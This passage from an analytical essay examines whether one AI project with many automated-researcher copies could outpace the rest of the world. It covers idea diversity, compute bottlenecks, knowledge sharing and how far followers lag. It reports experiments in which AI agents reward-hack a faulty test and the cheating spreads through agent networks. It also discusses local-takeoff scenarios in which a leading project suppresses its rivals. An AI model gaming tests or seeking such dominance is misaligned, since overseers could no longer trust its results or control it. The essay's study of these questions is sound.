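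Writing metaphors is also very different from doing research. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models from four developers the text of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses, which for a set of ten is 1 if all are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored 3.6. In biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

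Ten different hypotheses about the same question would score only about 3.2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, which is typical of such ideas. A score of 2.9 therefore doesn't mean that a model had three ideas and repeated them. Comparing one model with ten is more useful, and the result weakens Hanson's side as well as Yudkowsky's. If people outside the project come to rely on similar AI models for their ideas, the project loses less variety by ignoring them than it would have before.

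AI may already be narrowing the range of research. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and others' analysis of 41.3 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5%.

People working without AI still seem to produce more varied ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating new product ideas and found that people without AI produced the most diverse set. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, was 0.739 when a person chose the problem and an AI proposed the solution, and 0.575 when an AI agent repeatedly revised its own ideas to make them bolder. The gap might be smaller in a technical field, because product ideas draw on everyday life, where people have an obvious advantage.

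### Making copies differ

A project can give its copies different instructions, but this seems to help less than using different models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 16 agents that voted on the answers to questions in reasoning, medicine and other subjects. Some groups used one model, and others mixed three from different developers. In some groups, each agent also had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

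| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same instructions | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same instructions | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by counting independent lines of reasoning. In their model, each line has a probability *α* of finding a missing piece of evidence, so *K* lines leave at most (1 − *α*)^*K* of the original uncertainty. If *α* is 0.3, one line leaves at most 70% and two leave at most 49%. Sixteen agents that reason the same way count as one line, however much computing power they use.

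All three models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the questions had known answers, so the experiment tested accuracy rather than invention. The single-model results are averages over the three, so a mixed group may have done better partly because it included whichever model was best at a task. Still, personas alone raised the best accuracy by only half a percentage point. To get the larger gain, a project would need several models with different training, which costs far more than copying one.

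Rewording a request has a similarly modest effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and this increase could have been due to chance.

The variety of ideas that copies produce also depends on how they work together. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write more than 10,000 research proposals. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups playing junior researchers with no leader reached 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9.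 Chen and colleagues attributed the lack of variety more to the discussions than to the models, because agents that talk to each other tend to settle on the same direction.

An earlier study, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), reported more encouraging results. It found that larger groups, longer discussions and more varied personas each made ideas more diverse, though it relied on GPT-4 alone to judge their quality. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of AI agents on machine-learning research, found that among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to get better results. Together, these experiments suggest that a project could get considerably more variety from one model by letting its copies work apart for longer. They don't show that it could match the variety of the human research community, because none of them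 made that comparison.

### Mistakes that spread

Copies that share everything they learn can also share their mistakes. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit honest code or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the test.

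When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On Vaid's instructions, one agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

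In a research project, the equivalent would be a shortcut that makes experiments look successful. If all the copies adopted it, they would keep agreeing with each other, and if the project were secret, no outside laboratory could expose the error by failing to repeat the result. This seriously weakens the idea that one project could replace a whole scientific community, because outsiders find many of the errors in research.

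But such mistakes do not always spread. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments covered only one kind of task. A project with a well-behaved model might avoid the problem, but if that model had a different blind spot, all its copies would share it.

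### Competition inside one project

A company could set up rival teams of copies with separate budgets and records, and have them test each other's results. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, offer some support for this, although they reject the idea of one giant mind improving itself. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and expect it to grow "like a city" from interactions between billions of people and AI agents, a comparison similar to Hanson's.

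Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from single models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason through a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between several points of view, and strengthening this debate made their answers more accurate. Evans and colleagues also point out that an agent can split into copies, give them different tasks and combine the results. If so, one company might own a society of researchers. So although their argument is a good reason to doubt that a single undivided mind would do best, it does little to show that a single project wouldn't.

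*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports the most impressive test of such a society. Station, a simulated research community, was given the questions from three recent AI papers but not the findings. Its six agents, which ran on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, chose their own lines of research, ran experiments and published papers for each other to read. On average they rediscovered 62.7% of the original findings. With the same total time for experiments, an OpenAI system in which one agent directs the others rediscovered 15.4%, and versions of another centrally run system found between 14.4% and 20.6%.

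Station differed from its competitors in several ways, so its mix of models may not be the reason it scored higher. The competitors each used only one model, but they also lacked Station's supervisor, which stopped agents from abandoning difficult work, and its regular pauses for self-criticism. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the pauses on one task, Station's score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still about three times the best competing score. Running Station with six copies of one model would show how much the mix contributed.

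Even so, the agents often chose poor questions. Du and Chung asked a researcher who had worked on one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals outside that paper's findings. Three-quarters got a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for pursuing details that would reveal little. Internal competition would be a weaker substitute for independent selection if all the judges shared this preference for easy questions.

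### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Copies have the most trouble replacing knowledge that comes from hands-on experience. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientific papers leave out most failed experiments and much practical know-how, such as which published recipes work only after some undocumented adjustment. Models trained on those papers lack this knowledge, and running more copies does not supply it. Such knowledge can be very valuable. In 2016, chemists trained a program much simpler than these models on unpublished records of failed reactions, and it beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

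A project could ask its copies to simulate users, but a simulated nurse would have no information about nursing that the model lacks. To learn more, the project has to sell products and study how customers use them, or run its own experiments. Selling products gives competitors something to copy, and experiments take equipment and time.

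## Chips, experiments and other inputs that copies do not supply

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), written nine years before the debate with Yudkowsky, criticises forecasts that rely on autarky, or self-sufficiency. Hanson argued that people who expect huge technological changes often imagine some part of the future economy being far more self-sufficient than anything in today's. Examples included space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth, refrigerator-sized factories that can make any product, and software with enough common sense to work without people. Self-sufficient colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anybody wants to build them there. Hanson suspected that people imagine such self-sufficiency because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used.

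Local takeoff, which was on the same list, requires a powerful technology in which progress depends only on advances in that technology, and a small group that can keep making those advances at will. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. He considered self-sufficiency physically possible but thought few people would find it worthwhile. A small isolated group can do more than it once could, but still less than a small group that trades.

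In the essay, Hanson wrongly predicted that software as a whole would become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. Such programs came first. But the companies that built them buy their chips and much of their data from others, so Hanson was more accurate about how firms depend on each other than about how software would develop.

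### Automation does not imply local production

Hanson posted extracts from the essay in November 2008, in reply to Yudkowsky's essay on molecular manufacturing. In that essay, Yudkowsky had conceded that a firm working in secret cannot improve its hardware or make its electricity cheaper while other companies supply both. Running more copies of an automated researcher does not change this.

In the comments below the extracts, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Yudkowsky pointed out that automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still do the others. Hanson replied that a highly automated economy need not produce things locally. Each group might automate the part of production it does best and trade with the others, so a chip factory without workers would still have reason to trade with a laboratory without human researchers.

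Yudkowsky answered that the typical computer of 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information cost almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example now counts against his point. People who use a language model on a laptop usually send their requests to a distant data centre full of specialised chips. Cheap communication encouraged specialisation once data centres could do the job much better than laptops.

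A reader at Overcoming Bias made a better objection to Hanson, arguing that the firms to worry about were those like Google rather than isolated ones. Such firms use what the rest of the world makes but keep some of their own tools private, and they lose only the money they could have made by selling those tools. An AI project can likewise buy chips on the open market and do its research in secret, so it avoids the high cost of self-sufficiency.

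A project that owns a million chips can keep using them without further help from the company that made them, so buying chips does not by itself make the project dependent on other people's innovation. But if its progress requires better chips every year, the chip makers' inventions contribute to that progress and count toward the outsiders' share.

### What a project can store, buy or replace by thinking

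Chips keep for years, so a project could build up a large stock and use it for a while. The stock would not include any chips invented later. The project's AI copies could partly make up for this by writing more efficient software, which gets more work out of each chip. Electricity is harder to stockpile in the quantities that a data centre uses. A project can buy it or build its own power station, though the station would still require equipment from others. Better software reduces the electricity needed for a given task but does not eliminate the need for it.

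The same chips run both the copies and their experiments, so time spent running automated researchers is unavailable for testing their ideas, and unused time cannot be saved. If a project doubles the number of copies without increasing the total compute for experiments, each copy gets half as much for its experiments. The copies can respond by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and stopping failing tests early. The most disputed question about these inputs is how much such measures can make up for limited compute.

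Data is the easiest input to stockpile, because it takes up little space and does not wear out. Copies may also be able to improve it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that public collections of training text had improved mainly through better filtering and the addition of AI-written text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could do it too.

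Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work in AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat on, and that this takes data. Patel replied that AI research already has good scores, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a good answer for general learning ability but a weaker one for practical work, since a model that learns games quickly may still give a nurse bad advice. Patel's evidence also leaves out the data and practice tasks that the leading companies buy from specialists.

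Feedback from users is the hardest input to replace. A project can keep old records and pay testers, but the records go out of date as the product changes. Its own researchers do use its models for research, so a closed project could keep learning how to make better research tools while learning very little about what hospitals or farms need.

Tom Davidson, who helped estimate *r*, discussed these limits in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). He expected that neither a shortage of data nor poor performance outside the laboratory would stop AI software from accelerating. Even if he is right, a project whose AI excels only in the laboratory would be poorly placed to out-innovate the rest of the economy.

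### How a fixed input limits progress

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function:

*Y* = [*a·K^ρ* + (1 − *a*)·*L^ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, each measured relative to today's level, which is set to 1. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms can swap one input for the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its compute per researcher by *σ*%.

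With equal weights and a *σ* of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*)

If compute stays at 1, doubling research labour raises output to 1.33, ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour only doubles output, because 1/*L* can only fall to zero while 1/*K* stays at 1. Similarly, a researcher who spends half the day thinking and half waiting for experiments would get through only twice as much work if the thinking took no time.

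If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula with equal weights becomes the square root of *K·L*. A hundred times the labour then gives ten times the output, and output has no ceiling. Above 1, labour replaces compute even more easily. Below 1, the ceiling with equal weights is 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), which rises steeply as *σ* approaches 1.

| *σ* | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Own share needed to out-innovate outsiders |
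|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | over 33% |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | over 15% |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 | over 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none | no minimum |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none | no minimum |

The last column connects the ceiling to Hanson's argument. A project with an own share of *s* out-innovates everyone else combined when it multiplies its output by more than (1 − *s*)/*s*. If fixed compute limits that multiple to *C*, the project can succeed only if *s* is above 1/(1 + *C*). With a *σ* of 0.5, a company that makes 30% of the progress in its training methods would fall just short, even with unlimited copies and rivals whose output did not grow. With a *σ* of 0.83, its share would be well above the threshold.

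The own-share formula is the extreme case in which *σ* is infinite and *s* is the weight on the project's own work. For any finite *σ*, the formula overstates the project's strength.

A ceiling also slows progress when *r* is above 1. Better software still lets the project run more copies, but once compute is the limit, the extra copies add almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

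### Two answers from the same companies

Most estimates of *σ* come from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, used a figure of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that an acceleration based on software alone would soon stop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* in AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

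With compute measured directly, their estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which would mean that thinking could replace compute very easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

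The two answers differ because, relative to pay, calculations became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so many more calculations that pay shrank as a share of their costs, so they seem able to substitute calculations for labor. Experiments nearly as large as the biggest models became more expensive because those models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they can't do without them.

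Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how much compute a company used for research, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They described this result as similar, and in practice it nearly is, because a value of 0.89 still puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's output.

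The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu included this factor in their second version, but a fixed factor does not affect *σ*. The factor would matter if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones, because they could then run more useful experiments without new chips.

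### The reply to the bottleneck argument

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, lists reasons to expect a high *σ* in AI research. Economists usually estimate *σ* from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated researchers could increase labour many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to adapt their ways of working to a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might adapt in days or weeks.

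The usual estimates also count workers without accounting for how clever or fast they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times. That speed-up would be impossible if *σ* were 0.5 and today's inputs were in balance, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

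Davidson also argued that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, and that more efficient software does not increase their number. Davidson replied that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

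This reply is weaker than it seems, because growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that measured progress can continue with few new discoveries as long as companies keep buying more compute. A project with a fixed stock of chips would not have that source of progress.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepted that algorithms whose benefits grow with scale weaken the case for acceleration without new chips. In an example with invented numbers, a design might save only a tenth of the cost of a small training run but be four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. How much this matters depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare old and new methods every few months, their compute grows little between comparisons and so distorts the measurements only slightly.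 Davidson guessed that companies do this, and asked them to publish the data that would settle this.

In the 2025 note, Davidson put *σ* most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration but could stop it after software had improved a few thousandfold. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Part of the case was a judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, given how much abundant researchers could do. People who believe in the bottleneck reject that judgement, so it is a weak argument against them.

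### A newer estimate with two requirements

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to treating research labour as a single quantity. In the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli divided research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and set the *σ* between tasks at 0.61, a figure taken from a model of the whole economy built by Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI.

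If AI can do a fraction *α* of the tasks, unlimited copies multiply research output by at most (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)). This limit is about 6 times with half the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90% automated. To keep accelerating, a project has to automate more tasks and also make its software more efficient, because otherwise the same number of copies is spread over more work.

Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent data. The length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is probably fast enough to meet the first requirement. It is much less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough. It has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, which corresponds to *r*, is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to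 2.52.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Software progress kept accelerating without extra chips or staff in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warned against reading this figure as a probability. The more reliable result was that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

These simulations leave out experiments. In the model, compute is used only to run copies, so the 49% figure assumes that automated researchers never wait for a test or a training run. A shortage of compute for either would lower the figure.

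### Erdil's case for broad automation

Erdil has long doubted that automating research would be enough to speed up AI progress enormously. In his view, AI has progressed because companies kept getting more compute and data along with new ideas, and those inputs come from a large economy. AI would therefore have to automate a wide range of work, including making chips and collecting data, before its own progress could speed up that much. In 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that human-level AI was about three decades away. They were then starting Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work rather than research alone.

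Erdil now expects a faster pace. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November discussion between Erdil, who had moved to Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI systems with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data would improve themselves by many orders of magnitude. He said this might mean ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance at over 50%.

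Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly after that. Erdil did not think the evidence justified so much confidence. They disagree partly about whether a shortage of data is an external limit or a flaw in the software that better research could fix.

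Some people on the other side are less confident than Kokotajlo. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates apply after AI has automated its own research, while Erdil's figure also allows for the possibility that this won't happen within three years. The gap between them is therefore smaller than the phrase "broad automation" suggests.

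The best reply to Erdil is that improvements in AI carry over from one kind of work to another. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argued that automating AI research alone would produce AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel later gave the example of the transformer, which was invented to improve translation but turned out to work for text and images generally. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programming, then became useful elsewhere. A laboratory could therefore work on what it can measure in its own data centre and still improve its models at other jobs. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, examined the boldest version of this reply and quoted a forecast that automated engineers would solve all the remaining bottlenecks to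 automating everything.

Patel's examples show that AI can improve at most jobs without first taking over every job. But the transformer and the reasoning models spread during years when companies were buying far more compute, so they are poor evidence about a project limited to the chips it owns.

Such a project could also try to improve its chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips and builds more chips. A company could run the software loop inside its data centres, but for the other two it would need a chip factory or the cooperation of someone who has one.

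## How quickly rivals catch up with a leader

A company that sells chips to one AI project usually sells them to its rivals too, so better chips do little to widen a lead. The last step in Hanson's argument is that a project's discoveries also soon spread to everyone else. If automated researchers spread this way, the leading project's copies will compete with other projects' copies as well as with human researchers.

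### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson's 2008 list of factors, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, includes three that narrow a lead: leaks, shared standards and trade in inputs. A leak lets rivals copy the best design. Shared standards make a leak more helpful to rivals, because a copied component is of little use to a firm whose product it doesn't fit. Trade in inputs means the winner's suppliers gain when the winner does. Firms that own large stakes in one another also mind losing less, so they share more.

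The gap can also widen when one firm starts with more money or when an early win pays for the next round. In a crowded field, the best firm is usually only a little ahead of the second best but far ahead of the average. A race among many AI laboratories could therefore leave most of them far behind without giving the winner much of a lead over the runner-up.

Yudkowsky added that when competitors use very different designs, their results vary more and they find it harder to share standards. He also thought that competitors who expect steady, moderate rewards will share more than those who each hope to be first to a huge prize. He used this to explain why Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate with each other.

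### Can differently built AI systems share improvements?

In December 2008 Yudkowsky turned the point about different designs into a separate argument for a local takeoff. He observed that nobody writing a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge for it. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but the program still had to learn from them. Even two AIs running the same code could not easily trade what they had learned. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages.

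He expected the same problem with improvements to an AI's code. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built on different code, so the benefits of self-improvement would tend to stay with the AI that made the change. He granted that very sophisticated AIs could translate for each other and trade general insights. But AIs that understood such insights could already do AI research, and he thought the takeoff would have started by then.

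Even if AIs did share everything, Yudkowsky thought that unaided people would be left out, like a country that no one can invest in.

Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He said that almost every new technology begins in many styles and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Early inventors, for example, built steam-powered cars and sent letters through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, the popular designs attract more users and suppliers, and anyone who keeps to an odd standard is marginalized. He thought the designs at AI conferences varied so much because visionaries had imagined most of them and hardly anyone had built them. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to be compatible.

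Hanson was right that AI designs would be similar enough for developers to use each other's improvements. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, including many that handle images and speech, so a better way to train transformers is useful to nearly every developer. Human engineers have carried most improvements between systems by reading papers, changing jobs and rewriting code, whereas Yudkowsky had considered only AIs trading with each other.

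People who later scored the two men's predictions about learned knowledge have disagreed. Developers can attach a trained image network to a trained language model, and they can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal settings. But averaging generally works only if both networks started from the same partly trained model. As Yudkowsky would have expected, developers have no simple way to move a fact between language models that different companies trained separately, and companies usually train new models from scratch.

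Developers get around the barrier by training one model on text that another has written, a method called distillation. They used it early on to pass some of GPT-4's abilities to smaller models. The two models can have different designs, and the developer needs only the stronger model's answers, not its code. The obstacle Yudkowsky described is therefore real, but it does much less to keep improvements local than he expected.

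By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared methods (Yudkowsky, 2013). He still leaned towards a local takeoff, but no longer found the alternative completely unthinkable.

### Why the leading nation does not pull away

The same report discusses why the country that knows the most doesn't keep getting further ahead, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. Yudkowsky's answer was that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, human ancestors pulled steadily away from chimpanzees, which could not acquire their genes. Societies that had little contact have also grown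 far apart, as Europe and the Americas did before Columbus.

The passage supports Hanson less than it first seems to. The world has no runaway nation, but if that is because rivals imitate the leader, it doesn't show that progress builds on itself too weakly to produce one. It is also little evidence about a project that nobody can imitate.

Yudkowsky then described two extreme outcomes. In the local one, the only leading projects are a few that hide their methods, as hedge funds do. One of them finds an algorithm that takes its AI past *k* = 1. The project's seven-day lead grows into a technological gap large enough for it to shut down its rivals or restrict their growth.

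In the global outcome, many projects each get most of their improvements from the others, because an innovator earns more by selling a discovery to many buyers than by using it alone. Leads therefore stay small. For example, by the time one project is 90% of the way to predicting the shapes of proteins, another is already 88% of the way.

The real outcome could mix features of both. But Yudkowsky thought that if self-improvement produced gains quickly enough, one project would win regardless of other conditions. His example, which he himself found implausible, was a simple trick that produces superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds. The runner-up would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. The comparison with novels fails here because King, unlike the discoverer, gains nothing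 by keeping his book to himself.

Yudkowsky said he predicted a local takeoff mainly because he expected these large returns, and that the variety of AI designs mattered less. So even if he was wrong about sharing, that would undermine only his secondary reason for the forecast.

### What a single project could keep secret

A country's secrets can leak through thousands of firms and universities, whereas fewer people know a single project's secrets, and automated researchers may reduce the number further. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that leaks and spying would largely stop once AIs did the important work, because AIs don't take jobs with competitors and a human spy can't join a team of AIs. Kokotajlo also expected the leading project to be much harder to hack because of its better AI.

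Tom Davidson accepted that there would be less spying but doubted that spies and hackers had ever accounted for much of what rivals learned. He thought rivals had probably learned more about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from what the company sold and published than from spying. Even a public demonstration shows rivals that something is possible and gives them clues about how to do it. A project can avoid giving such clues only by keeping its products off the market, but then it loses income and user feedback.

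Automating research also creates a new risk for the leader. Someone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gets a complete automated researcher, whereas an engineer who leaves takes only part of what the company knows. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model.

### When everyone has copies

The leader's advantage can be enormous when its AI copies compete against human researchers. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed produced nearly sixteen times as much as 100,000 human researchers. If rivals have equally good AI, the number of copies each side can run depends on its compute.

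Let *c* be the leader's share of all the compute that goes into AI research, and let *e* be how many times as efficient its software is as everyone else's. If all the copies run at the same speed, the leader produces more than the others combined when

(*e·c*)^*λ* > (1 − *c*)^*λ*

Suppose the leader has 20% of the compute, software is equally good everywhere and *λ* is 0.5. The leader's output is the square root of 0.2, or 0.45, and its rivals' combined output is the square root of 0.8, or 0.89. The leader therefore produces half as much as its rivals combined, and needs software four times as efficient to match them.

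| Leader's share of compute | Output compared with everyone else pooled (*λ* = 0.5) | Software advantage needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.25 | 15.7 times |
| 11% | 0.35 | 8.1 times |
| 20% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 25% | 0.58 | 3 times |
| 50% | 1.00 | none |

Three of these rows roughly match real companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25% of AI compute, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%, according to notes on the podcast site PodRocket. Companies use much of that compute to serve customers, so their shares of research compute could be quite different.

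The leader needs an advantage of (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is its share of compute, whatever the value of *λ*. This matches the own-share formula's threshold for out-innovating, with share of compute in place of share of progress. The leader needs a smaller advantage if its better software makes each copy faster instead of allowing more copies, because speed carries no parallelisation penalty. With 20% of the compute and a *λ* of 0.5, copies that run twice as fast would be enough.

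All these figures assume that the rivals pool their work. Suppose instead that four rivals each have 20% of the compute and keep secrets from one another as well as from the leader. Each then produces as much as the leader. If all four make the same discoveries, together they discover no more than one of them would alone, and the leader matches them without any software advantage. If the parallelisation penalty comes mostly from duplicated work, the four will together discover between one and two times as much as the leader, depending on how much their work overlaps.

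Secrecy among the rivals also protects the leader, because each rival then has to catch up using only its own research. Hanson's argument therefore depends on outsiders learning from one another. Many separate laboratories repeating each other's work in private would compete with the leader much less effectively.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have mostly measured the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once an open-weight model can do research, every laboratory with enough chips can run an automated researcher, even if the leaders decide not to sell access to theirs.

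*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days. Part of Kimi's lag was the time since its release in November, when it was 64 days behind, and the lag will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

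Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider in computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model in that analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A British government institute had found a gap of four to seven months there, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

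The followers have stayed this close with far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, had to discover every method itself with less than a tenth of the compute, it would probably fall further behind each year. The fact that it has stayed close is good evidence that AI knowledge spreads quickly, though followers may find it easier to match a leader's test scores than its practical usefulness.

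The gap between countries has been less steady. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

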